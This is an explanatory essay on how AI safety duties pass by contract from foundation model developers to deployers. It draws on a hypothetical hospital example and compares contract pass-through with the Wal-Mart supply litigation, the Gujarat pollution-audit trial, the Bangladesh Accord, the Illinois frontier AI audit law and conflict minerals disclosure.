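# How AI safety duties pass by contract from foundation model developers to deployers

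## Contract pass-through and the conditions it needs

A foundation model is an AI model that one company, the developer, trains on broad data and other firms build many different products on. The developer usually sets rules for the model's use, but most people use the model through another firm's product, often several companies removed from the developer. Contract pass-through is meant to extend the rules to these companies by having each firm promise to follow them and to get the same promise from its own customers. Lawyers call the contract term that requires this a pass-through clause, and US procurement law calls it a flow-down.

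A deployment chain consists of the firms between the developer and the person the model's output affects. A deployer is any organisation in the chain that uses the model in its own product or operations.

### From a model developer to a hospital patient

Suppose a hospital uses software that turns doctors' notes into discharge instructions. (The example is invented, but the contract terms below are real.) A small company built the software on Anthropic's model Claude, which it accesses through Amazon Bedrock, a service where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models. A patient goes home with instructions that give the wrong dose.

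The software company has a contract with AWS for the cloud service and another with Anthropic for the model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and anyone who uses the model there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. The only other relationships are the hospital's contract with the software company and a legal relationship of some kind between the patient and the hospital. The hospital and Anthropic have made no promises to each other, and the patient has no agreement with any of the three technology companies.

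The contract chain is different for other models. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, for example, with Alibaba's licence as an additional term.

### The tools

The basic tool is the use restriction. Anthropic's August 2025 terms for Bedrock allow the customer "and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the company's Usage Policy, which lists forbidden and conditional uses. "Users" means the customer's own customers and end users, so it includes the hospital. The hospital never signed these terms, so they cannot bind it directly, but the software company can face consequences under them for what the hospital does.

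Developers have drafted stronger and weaker versions of this. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Google's cloud, since superseded, required the customer to use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its own users complied (Anthropic, 2024). That comes close to a true pass-through clause, since the obvious way for the customer to do this is to put the rules into its contract with those users. Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, treats any breach by a user as a breach by the customer. This gives the customer good reason to bind its users by contract, although the user clause doesn't require it to.

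A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, and whoever gives it owes compensation if the statement turns out to be false. A developer could in principle warrant that its model stays below a certain error rate on drug doses. Under its terms, Anthropic instead supplies the service and its outputs "as is". The customer has to judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a human should review them, and it must warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. So the small software company has to make these judgements about discharge instructions.

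An audit right lets one party inspect the other's records or premises. The Bedrock terms contain a weaker version, which requires the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the service. An incident notice clause requires a party to report problems. Cohere's customers must report a user's breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting off the user's access. Anthropic's notice clause covers compromised accounts and attacks on the service. A wrong dose on a discharge sheet would not, by itself, trigger either company's clause.

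Finally, Anthropic can terminate the contract for a material breach on 30 days' notice, unless the customer cures the breach in that time. Suspension is quicker, because Anthropic can cut off access once it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is violating the policy.

### Why the patient cannot enforce the clause

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a principle lawyers call privity. Intended beneficiaries are an exception. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, an outsider may enforce a promise if recognising that right is appropriate to carry out what the parties intended. An outsider who would merely have benefited from the promise does not have this right.

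The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied this test in 2009 to a chain much like the hospital's. The plaintiffs in *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (FindLaw) worked in factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua that supplied Wal-Mart. Wal-Mart's supply contracts set labour standards and stated that the company "will undertake affirmative measures", such as on-site inspection, to monitor them. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart knew of frequent violations, that only 8 percent of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that its low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the standards. The court took these allegations as true, as it had to at that stage, and still dismissed the case.

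The court based its decision on what Wal-Mart had promised. The paragraph on inspections was headed "Right of Inspection" and listed penalties for a supplier that failed the standards, but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The judges concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without taking on a duty to do so. The workers also argued that they were beneficiaries of the suppliers' promises to treat them properly. That argument failed against Wal-Mart because a beneficiary can sue only the party that made the promise, and Wal-Mart had received these promises. The court called the inspections that Wal-Mart did carry out gratuitous, and found that they created no duty of care.

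The court applied California law, which also governs Anthropic's Bedrock terms for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's power to ask questions and suspend access looks like Wal-Mart's power to inspect, which was a right and not a duty. If Anthropic never uses it, the patient will struggle to base a contract claim on that failure. She may well have a negligence claim against the hospital or the software company, but that claim would not depend on the clause. Awkwardly for whoever drafts these contracts, the firm at the top is safest if it reserves every right without accepting any duty.

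Regulators are not parties to these contracts either. A health authority can enforce health law against a hospital, but it has no standing to enforce Anthropic's usage policy against a software company unless a statute makes the contract clause compulsory or the government is itself the buyer.

### Private contracts as regulation

Even so, a chain of contracts performs some of a regulator's functions. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, the political scientists Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) extend the usual model, in which a regulator (R) makes rules for a target (T), by adding an intermediary (I) that helps apply, check or enforce those rules. The regulator need not be a state; it can be a private body that sets standards, for example. It uses intermediaries to supply what it lacks, such as people in the field, specialist knowledge, independence from the target, or legitimacy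 in the target's eyes.

In the hospital chain, Anthropic is the regulator (R), the software company is the intermediary (I), the hospital is the target (T), and the usage policy is the rule. The software company is in some ways well suited to its role, since it deals with the hospital every week and can switch off its account. But it isn't independent, because the hospital pays it. Abbott and colleagues warn that an intermediary may become too responsive to a target that pays for its services, especially when the target can shop around for another. A hospital that finds the software company's rules tiresome can look for another supplier.

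The software company is also a target, since the policy binds it first. The model allows for such overlaps, and for long chains of intermediaries and targets. *Enriching the RIT Framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) particularly stresses how intermediaries are selected. Unlike an inspection body, which gets its role because somebody thought it fit to inspect, the software company got its role by selling software.

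The fullest argument for relying on such contracts comes from environmental law. Vandenbergh (2007), in *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, argued that supply contracts fill gaps that governments leave. A country that imports goods has trouble regulating the foreign factories that make them, because treaties are slow and world trade rules can treat a restriction based on how a product was made as an illegal trade barrier. A large retailer can instead write environmental requirements into its purchase terms, which apply to suppliers abroad. The state spends little, since private firms draft the terms and enforce them by refusing to buy or by suing.

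Vandenbergh examined the stated policies of 74 large firms in eight retail and industrial sectors. Fifty-three percent of the firms imposed environmental requirements on suppliers, and those firms accounted for more than 78 percent of the group's $2.8 trillion in sales. These figures reflect what firms announced, and announcing a requirement takes little effort. Twenty-four firms set actual performance standards, while 22 required suppliers to obey local law, which may not add much where local law is weak. Vandenbergh concluded that private contracting works better as a gap-filler than as a replacement for government.

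The analogy with AI is weak in one respect, because a developer that enforces a usage policy is a seller, whereas Wal-Mart is a buyer that can threaten to stop paying. The developer's threat is to stop supplying, and it loses revenue each time it carries that out.

### When a deployer complies

Imagine a deployer that cares only about money. Following the clause costs it an amount c. If it breaks the clause, there is some chance q that the other party notices the breach and punishes it, and in that case the deployer loses an amount L. Its expected loss from breach is q × L, so it complies when

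c < q × L

If, for example, human review of every discharge instruction costs the hospital's supplier $40,000 a year and losing access to the model would cost it $500,000, then q must exceed 8 percent ($40,000 divided by $500,000). At 5 percent, the expected loss is only $25,000, so the supplier saves $15,000 on average by skipping the review.

Real firms are less calculating than this. Vandenbergh found that customer pressure, employee morale and managers' own convictions probably all help explain why companies adopt standards. L includes only some of these influences, as damage to reputation. The inequality still helps show where a clause can fail, and it yields three conditions that pass-through needs.

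The first condition is monitoring, meaning that the holder of the contractual right must be able to find out about a breach. Otherwise q is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters. Cloud distribution makes monitoring difficult. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that the technology behind Claude on Bedrock and on Google's Vertex AI gave Anthropic no access to customers' content there. Cohere's terms are similar and leave it with usage data such as volume. A developer in this position could tell that the software company's traffic had doubled but couldn't read a discharge sheet.

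Whether a duty is followed depends heavily on whether somebody can check compliance. Vandenbergh describes the political scientist Ronald Mitchell's comparison of two international rules against oil pollution from ships. Tanker operators largely ignored a limit on discharges at sea but complied far better with a requirement to install pollution-control equipment, partly because insurers and the societies that certify ships could check for the equipment during inspections they already ran. These bodies could also withhold papers that a tanker needed in order to trade. For a model deployer, a comparable requirement might be a filter or a review step that leaves a record. A general duty not to cause harm is more like the discharge limit because it is harder to check.

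The second condition is leverage. The party with the right must be able to impose a loss larger than the gain from breach, and have a reason to do so. Its ability to impose a loss mostly determines L. If the software company can move to a rival model within a week, losing Claude may cost it $250,000 instead of $500,000, which doubles the threshold for q from 8 to 16 percent. Contractual caps on liability can lower L further, and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) can raise it. The reason to act affects q, which is the chance that the developer notices a breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If it notices 20 percent of breaches and acts on half of those, q is 10 percent, and the clause holds at the original 8 percent threshold. If it acts on only a quarter of them because the customer is large, q drops to 5 percent and the clause fails.

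Some evidence suggests that parties write monitoring rights into contracts when they have a stake in using them. Vandenbergh looked at contracts that US companies filed with the securities regulator in late 2001. Among credit agreements with environmental terms, 60 percent gave a right to monitor after closing, compared with 3 percent of company acquisitions with such terms. A natural explanation is that a lender remains exposed to the borrower until the loan is repaid, while a buyer of a company soon controls it anyway. A developer is much less exposed to what happens in a hospital than a bank is to its borrower, unless the law or press coverage increases that exposure.

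The third condition is that the party who must act has the information it needs to comply. This information mainly affects c. A supplier that knows the model tends to confuse two units of measurement can test for that error cheaply, while one that doesn't know must search for whatever might be wrong. If this raises the cost of compliance from $40,000 to $100,000, q must exceed 20 percent. Sometimes the supplier can't get the missing fact at any price, and it then breaches the clause even if it wants to comply.

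### How the clause thins out along the chain

All of this concerns a single link. Suppose a clause imposing a safety duty has to pass from the developer to a cloud provider, then to a software company, then to a hospital, and each link passes it on 80 percent of the time. If the links succeed or fail independently, the clause reaches the hospital in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of cases, or about 51 percent. With five links, the figure is 33 percent. For the clause to get through three links 90 percent of the time, each link would have to work about 96.5 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative as well, and they cover only whether the clause arrives, not whether anyone complies with it.

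If two links each pass on a clause 80 percent of the time, the clause reaches the end of the chain 64 percent of the time. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the links are independent. If careful firms tend to do business with other careful firms, more clauses will get through than it suggests. The calculation still explains one feature of the Bedrock arrangement. Anthropic contracts directly with the software company, so the duty does not depend on AWS to pass it on.

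Supply chains for physical goods seem to pass requirements down less well than in the example. Vandenbergh found "little indication" that many of the environmental requirements reached beyond first-tier suppliers, the firms that sell directly to the company with the policy. It was unclear whether any firm had required compliance from the second or third tier. Ford applied its environmental requirement to its direct suppliers but only encouraged its use one tier further down. A clause can therefore be passed on in a weaker form, which would be missed by counting only whether it was passed on. Vandenbergh expected many of the standards to have little or no effect where the damage happens deep in the chain.

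### Duties have to travel both ways

Rules pass down the chain from the developer to the hospital, but the facts people need to follow them come from both ends. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers know their models' limitations and the failure modes found so far, but not how customers will use the models. An organisation like the hospital knows its own use best, but may never hear about failure modes identified further up the chain. (The paper calls such an organisation the "user" and keeps "deployer" for the firms in between.) The patient, whom the paper would call the "recipient", experiences the result but has no part in producing it.

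A working set of contracts needs to require developers to report known flaws down the chain and deployers to report uses and incidents back up it. The Bedrock terms let Anthropic ask customers how they use the service, and they warn customers in general terms that outputs may be false. They don't require Anthropic to report newly discovered flaws, though it may choose to publish them.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the organisation that has to manage it. A firm may keep the knowledge to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The firm that created the risk may not know it has done so. Or the risk may arise only when components from several firms interact, and nobody sees it until the product is in use. A disclosure clause can deal with the first problem, but it does much less for the second because firms can't disclose what they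 don't know. The third would require the firms to test the finished product together.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision, make the problem harder. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the knowledge gaps between model suppliers, system builders and deployers. They call the result a problem of many hands, in which responsibility is so divided that duties that depend on disclosure by suppliers do not reunite it.

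Upward reporting is also hard to secure because firms may prefer not to know about breaches. Thorough monitoring produces evidence of failure and a duty to intervene, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. Reed and colleagues make this point about regulation, but it applies equally to contracts. Cohere's terms treat a user's breach as the customer's own and require the customer to report it immediately, so a customer that reports a user also reports itself. In the earlier example, with a 10 percent chance of discovery and a loss of $500,000, silence costs the software company $50,000 on average. It will report the hospital's breach only if it expects the developer's response to an honest report to cost it less than that.

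## Third-party auditors: the Gujarat pollution experiment and factory inspections

Because firms have reasons not to disclose breaches, regulators and large buyers often rely on an outside auditor, a regulatory intermediary whose main job is to check compliance. But the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

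### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year and measure the pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions. The rules included safeguards. For example, the Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

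The researchers worked with the Board and included all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly put 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treated plants, they made four changes over 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of real measurements.
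- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Random assignment and central payment removed the plant's leverage over its auditor, which had encouraged false reports. The re-checks let the Board monitor the auditors, and accuracy pay gave it leverage over them, since a dishonest auditor now stood to lose up to 17,500 rupees per audit. Together, the changes repaired the Board's monitoring of the plants, but its leverage over them didn't change because the penalties for polluting stayed the same. The changes also didn't target the information condition, although some managers may have learned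 about their own emissions from the honest readings.

To measure the effect, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants under the old system near the end of the second year. The colleges found 44 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only about 16 percent, so about 29 percent of all readings were falsely reported as compliant. Auditors often reported readings just below the limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, they put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

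The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the treated plants than at the others. This suggests that the incentives changed how firms reported, and that the treatment hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

Treated plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

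The Board's penalties probably explain why. After its own inspections, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it exceeded ten times the limit. In the trial, auditors disclosed about 35 percent of excess readings under the old system and 86 percent under the new one. Multiplying the disclosure and punishment rates gives a rough estimate of q, the chance that a breach is both noticed and punished. If the Board treats audit reports like its own inspections, and if auditors are equally honest about large and small breaches, q for the dirtiest plants rises from about 25 to 60 percent. For plants slightly over the limit, where better monitoring did little, q stays below 9 percent.

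The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The treatment also did nothing about plants that filed no audit, which made up 26 to 36 percent of each group in each year.

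Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 assign auditors to companies at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules bar auditors from financial ties to the companies they audit, but Mongabay India points out that the rules don't address conflicts arising from how auditors are paid. The rules leave fees to later government guidelines.

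### What factory auditors record

The law required the Gujarat audits. Factory audits in global supply chains are closer to the AI case because they usually enforce a contract. A brand requires its supplier to follow a code of conduct and sends an auditor to check. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, such as blocked exits or excessive working hours.

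The analysis compared audits of the same factory over time. Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. All-female teams recorded about 5 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 percent more. Training in audit skills also raised the count, as did experience up to a point, but a graduate degree made no clear difference.

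The 8 percent effect can't be compared directly with the 80 percent fall in Gujarat, because the two numbers measure different things. Nobody re-checked these factories, so the study can't show how many violations every team missed. The brands also nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid may have had little say over which auditor came. The Gujarat plants could choose a lenient auditor, and that choice may well matter more than who pays.

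Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, shows how badly an audit can fail. The Italian certification company RINA certified it on 20 August 2012 under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. On 11 September a fire there killed nearly 300 workers, according to *Q & A* (2012), a statement by Social Accountability International, the non-profit behind the standard. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reported that locked exit doors trapped many of them.

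RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when its auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. A worker who had spent five years there told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that fire extinguishers went up only on the days auditors came. The cause of the fire is also disputed. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quotes a former head of the local industrial association who blamed sabotage, and a labour researcher who said the exits and windows were sealed. Sabotage could explain how the fire started but not why people couldn't get out. Even on RINA's account, the certificate was out of date within two months.

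Social Accountability International set the audit standard, a related body accredited RINA, and RINA used a subcontractor for the factory visit. The brands that bought from the factory were at least four steps away from the person who looked at the exits.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people. Many brands that bought clothes from the country then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* puts the number of brands at 220. The Accord was a binding contract. It obliged each brand to make its suppliers repair hazards by set deadlines, and to negotiate commercial terms that let the suppliers afford the work, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in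 Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. The duty on commercial terms lowers c, the supplier's cost of compliance, whereas most supply contracts are designed only to raise the cost of a breach.

The workers who sued Wal-Mart lost because the company had made them no promise. Under the Accord, the brands made promises to the unions, so the unions could enforce them. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration, arguing that they had failed to get factories repaired in time. Both brands settled, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) records. IndustriALL announced that one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, at most about $13,000 per factory, and another $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The brands' names remain confidential, which protects their reputations and so weakens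 the deterrent for others.

The RMG Sustainability Council, made up of brands, unions and manufacturers, now runs the inspections under a successor agreement. By 30 June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories covered. According to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), inspectors had verified repairs for 81 percent of these hazards. Including repairs that factories say are ready for inspection raises the figure to 88 percent. The gap is much wider for boilers, with 13 percent verified against 73 percent reported, partly because regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025.

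Anyone can look up a factory's inspection reports and progress on the website for the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, so brands and unions don't have to rely on the factory's own account of its progress. The repair plan lists what the factory has to fix. Workers can also report problems, and they filed more than 6,000 complaints in the programme's first ten years, according to the International Accord.

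These are good results for a private contract, but they measure repairs and there is no control group, so we can't tell how many accidents the Accord prevented. Averages can also hide unfinished work. When factories under the first Accord had fixed or reported fixing 81 percent of the initial hazards, only 107 factories had completed every initial repair, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*.

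The arrangement has critics on both the manufacturers' and the workers' side. According to The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left*, the manufacturers' association declared that any clause contradicting Bangladeshi law was void, while the labour activist Kalpona Akter complained that the new council had inspected too few factories during the pandemic. The article also counted 1,039 factories that were still not fully safe. Devex reported that workers in safer buildings still earned low wages and feared speaking up. The contract also covered only the signatories' suppliers. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* estimated that another 800 to 1,000 factories fell outside the Accord and both of the other inspection schemes set up after the disaster.

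### Who could audit AI companies

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. California and New York have similar safety laws without that requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit from 1 January 2028. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks and made certain disclosures about its models.

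The developer chooses the auditor and pays it, much as the Gujarat plants did before the trial.

| | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat trial | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Terms of payment | Negotiated with the plant | Flat rate, then tied to accuracy | Negotiated, but not tied to the audit's results |
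| Re-checks | None routinely | 20 percent of readings | None required |

The Act's safeguards bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and require the developer to publish the report with appropriate redactions. But a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year, so auditors who want repeat business still have a reason to be lenient. Reputation may help if only a few firms can do the work. Duflo and colleagues think concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

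Leverage is also limited. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first-violation maximum is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the audit duty begins.

The audit duty doesn't cover deployers, such as a hospital that uses a model or a software company that builds on one, unless they also train a frontier model and meet the revenue threshold. One penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the Act requires only large frontier developers to file that statement. The audit affects deployers indirectly at most. A developer must publish its model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and the auditor checks that it has done so but doesn't have to check whether customers follow the restrictions. The risks that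 developers must plan for involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a wrong dose on one patient's discharge sheet wouldn't qualify.

Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat design by having a state agency assign the auditors and pay them from a pool. The state will collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of administering the Act, but using those fees to pay auditors would probably take an amendment. The assignments might need to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

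Deployers are harder to audit because there are so many of them. An agency or developer could inspect a random sample, as the engineering colleges did. Gateways that sell access to models could also check on their customers, but they would be auditing the companies that pay them.

Developers could also follow the Accord's example by promising an outside body, such as a patients' organisation, that they will require audits of deployers in high-risk fields and publish the results. If a developer then ignored its own policy, the organisation could take it to arbitration, whereas the patient in the hospital example has no contract to enforce. Getting developers to sign would be difficult, since the clothing brands did so only after Rana Plaza had put them under intense public pressure.

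## Conflict minerals: tracing suppliers through many tiers

The clothing brands in the Accord knew which factories to inspect because they could name the ones that made their clothes, but a phone company usually can't name the mine that produced the tantalum in its phones. In 2010 the US Congress told companies to find out, and their yearly filings since 2014 show how much they can learn when their questions have to pass through many firms.

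The law calls tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold "conflict minerals" because armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) raise money from them, for example by charging miners for access to mines. Phones contain tantalum in their capacitors and tin in their solder.

### What the rule requires

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to write a disclosure rule. The SEC adopted it in 2012. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the steps in GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024):

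1. A company that files regular reports with the SEC, whether American or foreign, checks whether it makes products that need any of the four minerals, or pays another firm to make them. If not, it has nothing to file.
2. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". This is a good-faith attempt to learn whether the minerals came from the DRC or the nine countries that border it. The company describes the inquiry and its result each year on a document called Form SD.
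3. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the region and may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence. This means investigating the source of the minerals and the chain of firms that handled them, using a recognised method. Nearly all companies use one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which includes independent audits of smelters.
4. If the company still has reason to believe this after due diligence, it attaches a longer conflict minerals report.

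The rule requires companies to report purchases that supported the conflict, but it doesn't ban those purchases. Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company faces no sanction if it discovers that it made them.

The original rule relied on embarrassment by making companies list any products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that requiring this statement violated companies' right to free speech. SEC staff then announced that companies didn't have to label their products, and needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. The label was probably the rule's most damaging consequence for companies, so the rule lost much of its force before the first filings were due.

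### How the rule became a questionnaire

The rule binds companies that report to the SEC, but it doesn't bind many of the smelters, traders and miners who know where the minerals came from. Companies therefore have to get this information through their suppliers. Industry representatives told GAO that the rule gives companies a reason to require compliance from suppliers. Some companies' policies also say that they may stop buying from a supplier that could be supporting armed groups. Requirements like these work as a pass-through clause that starts with the buyer and moves up the chain towards the mine.

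Suppose a phone company buys circuit boards from an assembler, which buys capacitors from a component maker, which buys tantalum from a smelter. The phone company sends the assembler a questionnaire. The assembler can't answer it without asking the component maker, which has to ask the smelter. The smelter's answer comes back by the same route, and each firm along the way combines it with answers about other parts.

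Most companies survey their suppliers with the same form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, which asks for the minerals' countries of origin and the smelters that processed them. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, which helps companies with sourcing, developed the form. GAO estimates that 95 percent of the companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, and that 93 percent of those used the template.

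Suppliers often answered poorly or not at all. Among companies that ran a survey, 42 percent reported that some suppliers hadn't replied. Some distributors refused, saying they weren't manufacturers. About 43 percent of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers, and 66 percent had trouble with complex supply chains or with answers that didn't relate to particular products. For example, a component maker may list every smelter it uses for any customer, so a phone company receives the names of smelters that didn't supply metal for its phones.

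Tracing depends on the number of suppliers as well as the number of tiers. An industry representative told GAO that a company may work with about 1,000 suppliers across all tiers. A product might have only 50 parts that contain tin, each from a different supplier. If each supplier has a 98 percent chance of tracing its tin correctly, independently of the others, the company can trace all its tin only 36 percent of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup>). The company needs all 50 answers to rule out the DRC region as a source, although one answer is enough to establish that some of the tin may come from there.

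### What companies found out

The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. SEC officials attribute the fall to mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in what companies make. Industry representatives suspect that some companies stopped filing because they didn't expect to be punished.

The table combines results from GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) and the 2024 report. The last two columns cover only companies that did due diligence.

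| Year of filing | Companies filing | Gave a preliminary answer on origin | Could not determine origin after due diligence | Could say whether armed groups benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 67% | about 3% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 53% | 3% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 62% | 15% |

GAO estimated the percentages from random samples of filings, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the changes in the fourth column may be largely due to chance. The rise in preliminary answers between 2015 and 2023 is statistically significant. But in their preliminary answers, companies often reported only that the minerals may have come from the region, and most companies that investigated further couldn't determine whether they had. The series ends with the 2023 filings because GAO's 2024 report was the last the law required.

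Of the companies sampled in 2022 and 2023, every one that could determine whether its minerals had benefited armed groups said they had not. Industry representatives told GAO that some companies fear a consumer backlash if they disclose risks, and that companies hesitate to claim their minerals are clean unless they are certain. The safest answer for such a company is that it could not determine whether its minerals benefited armed groups, which the rule allows if the company has made the required effort. Spending more on tracing may only uncover something the company would rather not publish.

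Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed every conflict minerals report that companies had submitted to the SEC, covering more than 1,300 corporations. Almost 80 percent couldn't determine their minerals' country of origin, and only 1 percent could confidently certify themselves conflict-free. Companies were less likely to declare their products conflict-free if they were internationally diversified or had large, dispersed supply chains.

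Kim and Davis (2017), in *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals*, argue that outsourcing has made it harder for companies to see how their products are made. They contrast Ford's River Rouge plant, which made its own steel, glass and cement, with Apple, which works with at least 200 suppliers and 242 smelters and refineries. This explanation is plausible, but the study measured what companies were willing to declare. A large multinational may also have more cautious lawyers and more to lose from a false claim, so caution could account for part of the difference in what companies declared.

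Tulane University and Assent Compliance estimated that the second year of filings cost companies $709.7 million and took 6 million staff hours, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study gives mixed reviews to companies filing conflict minerals reports*. That is about $550,000 and 4,700 hours for each of the 1,283 companies that filed in 2015. Assent has an interest in the subject because it sells compliance software, but even half that amount would be a lot to spend when the answer was usually "could not determine".

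### Why companies still file

The SEC has barely enforced the most demanding part of the rule. In April 2017 its staff announced that they wouldn't recommend action against a company that skipped due diligence and the longer report. According to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), that position still stood in May 2026. Companies must still make the country-of-origin inquiry and file Form SD. The staff's position doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still bring a case over skipped due diligence, but the chance of punishment has been close to zero since 2017.

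Companies have had little reason to fear SEC penalties for skipping due diligence since 2017, but GAO estimates that 94 percent of those that filed in 2023 still carried it out. Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End?* reports that most companies continued to attach the longer report, partly because they saw no reason to change and partly because they weren't sure how to apply the staff's statement. Two American manufacturers, Xylem (2026) and Gorman-Rupp (2026), attached one to their filings for 2025. An industry representative told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and the fear of losing business, so pressure from customers seems to have partly replaced the threat of SEC penalties.

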